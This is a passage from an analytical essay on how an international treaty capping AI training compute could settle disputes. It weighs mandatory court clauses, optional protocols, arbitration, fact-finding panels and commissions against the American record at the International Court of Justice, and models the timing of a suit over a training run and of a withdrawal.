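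The oil platforms case is an exception even to this account, because it was about military force but did not lead to an exit for two decades. Who was president probably mattered too. All three American exits came under Republicans, while the rulings in favor of Iran in 1996 and Libya in 1998 came under a Democrat, Bill Clinton. Three exits are too few to separate the effect of a president's views from the effect of the cases that happened to arise during the term.

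## Dispute settlement clauses for an AI treaty

The Council of Europe, a European human rights organization, lets countries outside Europe join its *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The convention gives no party a right to sue another. Under Article 29, parties in a dispute must seek a settlement "through negotiation or any other peaceful means of their choice", which can include a meeting of all the parties.

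The convention also excludes most of the disputes that might lead to a serious suit. It does not cover national defense or most research on systems not yet in use, and a party need not apply it to activities that protect its national security. A party can leave a little over three months after giving notice.

It allows only one reservation, for federal countries. If a matter falls under the authority of a country's states and the constitution does not require them to legislate, the federal government only has to inform the states of the rules and encourage them to act. The State Department did much the same after the LaGrand judgment. If the consular convention had contained a similar clause, the United States might not have breached it when Texas refused to reopen its cases.

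Private researchers have proposed much stricter agreements. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) sets out a draft treaty that borrows from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. A later draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that wants governments to halt work on superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training any AI model with more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps used to measure computing power, or compute.

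Under Article XI of the proposed agreement, a state that suspects a breach notifies the accused state and an Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China. The accused state must acknowledge the notice within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If that does not settle the matter, the council can ask the agreement's technical body for documents, hold closed sessions with experts and decide whether there was a breach. It can then demand more monitoring, make the state give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions", which can include cyberattacks and military strikes.

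Scher and colleagues modeled this procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows ten days for an explanation. That convention also encourages parties to take disputes to the International Court of Justice if both agree, but the AI draft does not mention the Court. The council would decide cases in which its founding members are the most likely defendants. Inspecting a suspected site would require the council's consensus, so either founder could block an inspection on its own territory. Neither could outvote the other on whether a breach had occurred, unless the rules barred the accused from voting. Nicaragua faced the same obstacle in the Security Council in 1986, when the United States vetoed a resolution calling for compliance with the Court's judgment against it.

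*Treaty-Following AI* proposes that states build AI agents that obey instructions except where an action would break a chosen treaty. Someone must still decide what the treaty means. The article considers whether agents could apply the ordinary rules of treaty interpretation, and whether states could write special treaties with their own "arbitral or adjudicatory bodies". One can infer that an adjudicator might be useful before any breach, by giving an interpretation that every party's agents had to apply. The article covers only agents that governments deploy, so it does not address a private company that trains too large a model.

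### Talks between Washington and Beijing

A limit on the most capable AI would need both the United States and China, and they have announced no binding treaty. They held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and later that year their presidents affirmed that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. According to the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, the Geneva channel did not continue after the change of American administration.

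Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in May 2026 to start a new dialogue on AI (Xiao, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, 2026). At their Washington summit in September, they formally established it and agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House said the dialogue's purpose was "to exchange views on risks and benefits" (quoted in ChinaTechNews.com, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). Mills, in *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (2026), reported that Trump meant to leave regulation of advanced AI "exactly where it is".

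On 20 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). This promise is broader than the one about nuclear weapons, but a court could not apply it without a text that defined "involved".

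The two governments use different names for the subject. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, the White House said that the leaders had agreed to call it "super intelligence", but the Chinese government's English text still calls it AI. Differences between language versions can matter in court, as the French text of the Statute did in the Nicaragua case.

### Six ways to settle a dispute

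No government has tried any of these designs in a treaty limiting AI, so predictions about whether the United States would join such a treaty and stay in it are inferred from how it treated older agreements.

| Design | Can the accused state prevent a decision? | Closest American experience |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory jurisdiction clause | No | Treaty of Amity with Iran: sued repeatedly, then left |
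| Optional protocol | Only by staying out, or leaving before the suit | Two Vienna protocols: joined, sued under both, left both |
| Consent case by case | Yes | Genocide Convention: suit dismissed in 34 days, still a party |
| Arbitration or agreed chamber | Yes, unless an outsider can fill empty seats | Gulf of Maine: complied; ELSI: lost and kept the treaty |
| Panel that only finds facts | Yes, if inspectors need its permission | None at the Court |
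| Consultative commission | Yes | Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty: left in 2002 |

#### A mandatory clause

A state that suspected a breach would try diplomacy first, then file an application and probably ask for an interim order. The accused state could object to jurisdiction, but it would have few grounds for objecting if the clause were clearly written.

The United States accepted clauses giving the International Court of Justice jurisdiction over disputes in its commercial treaties after the Second World War and in the aviation conventions of the 1970s. Since 1986 it has usually avoided them in major conventions, by Senate reservation or by opting out. The drafters of an AI treaty could forbid reservations, as the Council of Europe largely did in its own AI treaty. But a senator who objected only to the court would then have to vote against the whole treaty, and 34 such senators could defeat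 it.

A mandatory clause also means that a government can escape the judges' jurisdiction only by leaving the treaty and giving up the limit on AI. That might persuade it to stay, because its rivals would be free to train models of any size if it left. The United States lost nothing comparable when it ended the Treaty of Amity. But if a government were angry enough to leave anyway, a dispute over one training run could end the limit for everyone. The American cases cannot show which effect would be stronger, because none of the agreements the United States left was worth nearly as much to it as a limit on AI would be.

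A treaty's wording also affects how easily a state can sue under it. Iran relied on a promise of "freedom of commerce" to sue the United States over naval attacks and sanctions. A duty to "develop AI responsibly" would invite similar suits, whereas a numerical limit on training would leave a claimant much less room to argue about what the treaty requires.

#### An optional protocol

Under an optional protocol, every party to the treaty would accept the limit on compute, but only some would accept the court's jurisdiction. The court could hear a dispute between two members of the protocol, as it could under a mandatory clause. Diplomats would handle any dispute involving a state outside the protocol.

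An optional protocol on dispute settlement is the design the United States has found easiest to join and to leave. It left the protocols to the Vienna conventions on diplomatic and consular relations but stayed in the conventions themselves. This design would be an advantage for an AI treaty, because a state angry at a court could leave the protocol and remain bound by the treaty's limit on AI.

The weakness of an optional protocol is that the states under most suspicion can stay out. If the United States joined and China did not, smaller countries in the protocol could sue the United States, but it could not use the protocol to sue China. Drafters could provide that the protocol takes effect only when both have joined, much as Britain now accepts suits over nuclear weapons only if the other nuclear powers take part. They should also include an exit clause with a fixed notice period, which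 the Vienna protocols lacked.

#### Consent case by case

Here the accused state sees the accusation before it decides whether to accept the case. If it refuses, the case ends, as happened with Yugoslavia's suit against the United States over the NATO bombing.

The Senate would have little reason to object to a clause requiring a state's consent to each case. It attached this condition to the conventions on genocide and racial discrimination, and the United States remains a party to both. But the treaty would lose almost all of its deterrent effect, because a government that had deliberately broken the limit would refuse consent.

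The arrangement could still help with honest disagreements. Suppose a company trains a model with slightly less compute than the limit and then trains it further on new data. Two governments might disagree about whether the compute from both runs should be added together and counted against the limit, and both might rather have an answer than a long quarrel. Canada and the United States took their Gulf of Maine boundary dispute to the Court for a similar reason.

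#### Arbitration or an agreed chamber

In an arbitration, each government would usually name at least one arbitrator, and the two would agree on the rest. Switzerland, the Netherlands, Uruguay, the United Kingdom, Lithuania, Japan and Botswana wrote a handbook on the Court that describes arbitration as flexible and quick but costly. Arbitration is not always quick, though. The Iran–United States Claims Tribunal has still not decided a case that Iran filed in 1996.

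The United States has its best record at the Court in cases heard by chambers, but the Gulf of Maine and ELSI cases concerned fishing grounds and a factory rather than national security. When the United States proposed in 1988 to settle disputes with the Soviet Union in chambers, it excluded national security, which a Chinese complaint about an American frontier model would almost certainly involve.

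A panel chosen by the parties would only partly solve the problem of secret evidence, which the United States raised in the Nicaragua case. On an American-Chinese panel, China would name at least one of the members who saw the American evidence.

An accused government can also stall by refusing to appoint an arbitrator. The aviation conventions allow six months for organizing an arbitration, which would be far too long for a training run that takes days. An AI treaty would need to let an outsider appoint any missing arbitrators within a week or so.

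#### A panel that only finds facts

A technical panel would examine chip inventories, electricity use and computer logs, and report how much compute a run had used, but it would not rule on whether anyone had broken the law. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, a state must admit inspectors within 24 hours of the council calling for an inspection. The accused and accusing states must both approve the team, and no party has to accept more than twenty such inspections a year.

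The United States has no experience at the Court that closely matches this. One of its objections in the Nicaragua case was that judges could not establish facts in the middle of a conflict. A panel of engineers would answer that objection, because engineers with access to a data center are better placed to count computing operations than the Court's fifteen judges.

If a treaty sets a numerical limit on compute, a panel of engineers threatens a government almost as much as a court would. Once the engineers report that a run used five times the permitted compute, everyone knows there was a breach. Their report would be less conclusive for a run near the limit, because they would have to estimate how hard the chips had worked, and an estimate of 60 percent of full speed gives twice the total that an estimate of 30 percent does. They also could not decide legal questions, such as whether a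 government was responsible for a run that a private company had concealed from it.

#### A consultative commission

A commission is a standing group of officials from both sides who meet, often in private, to ask about suspicious activity and agree on how to interpret unclear rules. The American-Soviet Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 had one. The new American-Chinese dialogue and incident channel could together become another if a treaty gave them a permanent legal basis.

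Joining the commission would be easy because no one could outvote either side, but it would still need suitable people. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes the 2024 Geneva meeting as a mismatch because the United States sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign policy officials.

A commission cannot decide anything if a party objects. Using a commission instead of a court also does not guarantee that a government will stay in a treaty. President George W. Bush withdrew the United States from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, even though no court could hear a case about it.

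### A security exception that each state applies for itself

Any of the binding designs could include an exception for measures that a state "considers necessary" for its security, and American negotiators would probably ask for one. Its effect would depend on where the drafters put it.

Suppose the United States accepted a mandatory clause but reserved the right to exclude any dispute it considered a matter of national security. If it then sued China over an illegal training run at a Chinese military laboratory, China could rely on the American reservation through reciprocity and declare the dispute a matter of Chinese security. Bulgaria escaped an American suit in this way.

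If the drafters made the security exception a defense on the merits, the case would go ahead and the judges could check whether the state had invoked the exception in good faith. That review is lenient, since a government that trained a model for its armed forces would have a genuine security reason even if its rivals had signed the treaty mainly to prevent such models. Leaving out the words "it considers" would allow a stricter review, as in the Oil Platforms case.

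A security exception is unusually wide for AI because the same model may write software, analyze intelligence and plan military operations. A government could describe almost any large training run as a security measure. The Council of Europe could leave defense out of a human rights treaty and the treaty would still be useful, but a compute limit with the same exception would leave out many of the systems that governments most fear in a rival's hands. Scher and colleagues avoid this problem by applying the limit to military and intelligence data centers while allowing different forms of monitoring there.

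The best argument for an exception is that a government able to refuse a damaging case has less reason to leave. The American record supports this only weakly. The reservation to the Genocide Convention seems to have made it easier for the United States to remain a party, but the Connally Reservation did not stop the United States from withdrawing its acceptance of the Court's compulsory jurisdiction in 1985.

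### A suit over a training run

If a treaty limited the training of AI models to 10²⁴ operations and had a mandatory dispute settlement clause, state A could bring a case against state B when it believed that a company in B was training a model above the limit and B denied it. The case might move at the speed of Nicaragua's suit against the United States, which was quick by the Court's standards. Nicaragua obtained an interim order after 31 days, a ruling on jurisdiction after 231 and a judgment on the merits after 809.

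The company has 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Each can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at full speed, and about half that is a reasonable guess for a real training run. At that rate, the chips together perform about 5 × 10¹⁸ operations a second and reach the limit in 56 hours.

| Time since the run began | Stage | Compute used, as a multiple of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 5 days | Deadline for an explanation in the draft by Scher and colleagues | 2 |
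| 31 days | Interim order | 13 |
| 231 days | Ruling on jurisdiction | 100 |
| 809 days | Judgment on the merits | 350 |

In the table, A complains on the day the run begins. A real complaint would probably come later, because A would first have to find out about the run. The company would exceed the limit before even the five-day deadline passed. A company with 100,000 chips would exceed the limit in under six hours.

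No court could stop such a run in time unless the government ignored an order for weeks while the company kept going. A later judgment could still require B, for example, to shut the model down, give up chips or admit inspectors. A shutdown is hard to verify because someone may have copied the model, but inspectors can count chips.

A would also have to show that B was responsible for the company's run. Nicaragua failed to show that the United States was responsible for the Contras' abuses. A treaty could avoid this problem by requiring each government to prevent illegal runs on its territory. A would then have to prove only that B had failed to take the steps the treaty required.

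### Which suits survive an exit

B might respond to the accusation by leaving the treaty. Under the *Nottebohm* rule, the Court keeps jurisdiction over a suit that A files before B's withdrawal takes effect. The length of the notice period therefore determines how long A has to file.

| When A files | No notice period | Six months' notice | Twelve months' notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The day before B gives notice | Survives | Survives | Survives |
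| Three days after | Too late | Survives | Survives |
| Nine months after | Too late | Too late | Survives |
| Thirteen months after | Too late | Too late | Too late |

The second row describes Nicaragua's position in April 1984, except that Nicaragua had the protection of a six-month notice period. Without one, B could withdraw as soon as it heard that A was preparing a suit.

A suit that survives may still come too late to enforce the limit. If A files suit and B gives notice the next day that it is leaving the whole treaty, B is free to train larger models once the notice period ends.

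| Notice period | Limit stops binding B | Ruling on jurisdiction, day 231 | Judgment on the merits, day 809 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Day 1 | 230 days too late | 808 days too late |
| Six months | Day 184 | 47 days too late | 625 days too late |
| Twelve months | Day 366 | 135 days to spare | 443 days too late |

The Court could still hold that B had broken the limit while it was bound, and could award compensation, as it held the United States responsible to Iran after the Treaty of Amity had ended. But it could not order B to keep to a limit that no longer bound it. The notice period would have to be longer than two years and two months for the merits judgment to arrive while B was still bound. Even the two years' notice in the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 would have been about eleven weeks too short.

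An optional protocol changes this result. If B left only the protocol, the limit would still bind it on day 809, and the judges could order B to comply. On this point the American record supports a separate protocol, but only for a government willing to stay in the main treaty.

Published proposals disagree about how much notice a state should give before withdrawing. Scher and colleagues propose twelve months, during which the departing state would hand over or disable its large groups of AI chips. Under their proposal, a state could leave if it "decides" that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests, so it would judge the grounds for itself. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends four months, because the fastest construction of a frontier data center so far took about that long. Members could then leave in time to stay ahead if a country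 outside the treaty began to build one.

Finke's reason is sound for the limit, but four months is only a little over half the time the Court took to rule on jurisdiction over Nicaragua. The drafters could, for example, free a state from the limit after four months but leave it open to suits about its earlier conduct for another two years. That would also allow suits over breaches discovered soon after the state had left. Finke also mentions the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons as a possible model, because it keeps a departing state bound while it is in an armed conflict. An AI treaty could similarly delay an exit while a case was pending, but the delay would need a time limit, or opponents could hold a state in the treaty by filing one suit after another.

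Finke would leave out an exit clause if no country outside the treaty could develop frontier AI. That would be riskier than it looks, because the United States withdrew from the Vienna protocols even though they had no exit clause.

### Speed, secrecy and verification

The consular cases suggest that a quick interim order can sometimes protect what is at stake in a case, as it did for three Mexican prisoners in 2003. That would be harder with an AI training run, which can end within days and produces a model that is easy to copy.

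Data centers fit a court's timetable better than training runs do. According to Finke, the fastest planned construction of a gigawatt-scale center takes twelve months, so a suit filed when construction began could reach a ruling on jurisdiction before the center opened. This suggests that a treaty relying on judges would do better to limit large concentrations of chips, or require states to declare them, than to rely only on a limit for each run. Scher and colleagues propose both kinds of rule, and would allow groups of more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, only in monitored facilities.

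The Nicaragua case is also a poor guide because much of its evidence was public, whereas evidence of an illegal training run would be in company records and intelligence files. A claimant with only intercepted messages or a spy's account might lose, or might decline to sue to protect its source. The draft by Scher and colleagues tries to solve this problem with inspections and whistleblower protection. Without similar measures, a court clause would be nearly useless against a party that cheated carefully.

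A judgment under an AI treaty may in one respect be easier to carry out than those in the consular cases, in which the president could not make Texas comply. Congress could give a federal agency power over the few companies that can afford the largest training runs, and the agency could then carry out a judgment without asking any state court. Congress would have to grant that power when the United States joined the treaty, because after *Medellín v. Texas* the treaty alone might not give any official the power to stop a company.

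The other parties would also have a stronger response than Paraguay or Nicaragua had. If the United States broke a compute limit, China could break it too. That threat might do more than a judgment to keep the United States within the limit, but carrying it out would destroy the agreement.

### Deterrence against the risk of losing a member

Supporters of binding settlement can argue that a government is less likely to cheat if its rival can prove the breach before an independent body. The punishment would mostly be damage to the government's reputation, since China and the United States can both veto enforcement in the Security Council. That damage might still matter to a government that relied on dozens of other countries to keep to the limit.

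A better argument for a court is that without one, a wrong accusation could start a war. The draft by Scher and colleagues lets a state attack another's data centers as a last resort if it has "credible evidence" of a forbidden project, and the council reviews the attack afterward. An independent finding within days would at least give the accuser a reason to wait and the accused a way to clear its name. A full case at the Court could not produce a finding that quickly, but a standing panel might.

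A pending case can also help the two sides settle. The seven governments cite Ecuador's suit against Colombia over aerial herbicide spraying, which ended in an agreement that both countries said would have been difficult to reach without the Court. That dispute, though, was about damage near their shared border, and neither country had to reveal military secrets.

However, a court clause could lead the United States, which would be the treaty's most important member, to stay out or withdraw, because frontier AI is at least as sensitive as the subjects of the suits that preceded earlier American withdrawals. The evidence that a clause would keep the United States from joining is stronger than the evidence that a suit would make it leave, because the Senate has insisted on limits to such clauses in several treaties, while the United States has withdrawn only a few times.

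States could still leave a treaty that gave the court no role. Besides the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the United States left a treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2019, citing Russian violations. The lack of an accepted way to settle such accusations may have weakened the missile treaty, though Russia might have ignored a ruling anyway.

A court will rarely have a case to decide if the parties cannot detect cheating, so a clause that frightens senators would achieve very little. If the parties can detect cheating reliably, other governments can respond to a clear breach without waiting for judges. A court would then be most useful for disputed cases, such as a model trained in two stages or a company that deceived its own government. The accused state also has the least to hide in such cases and might agree to a ruling.
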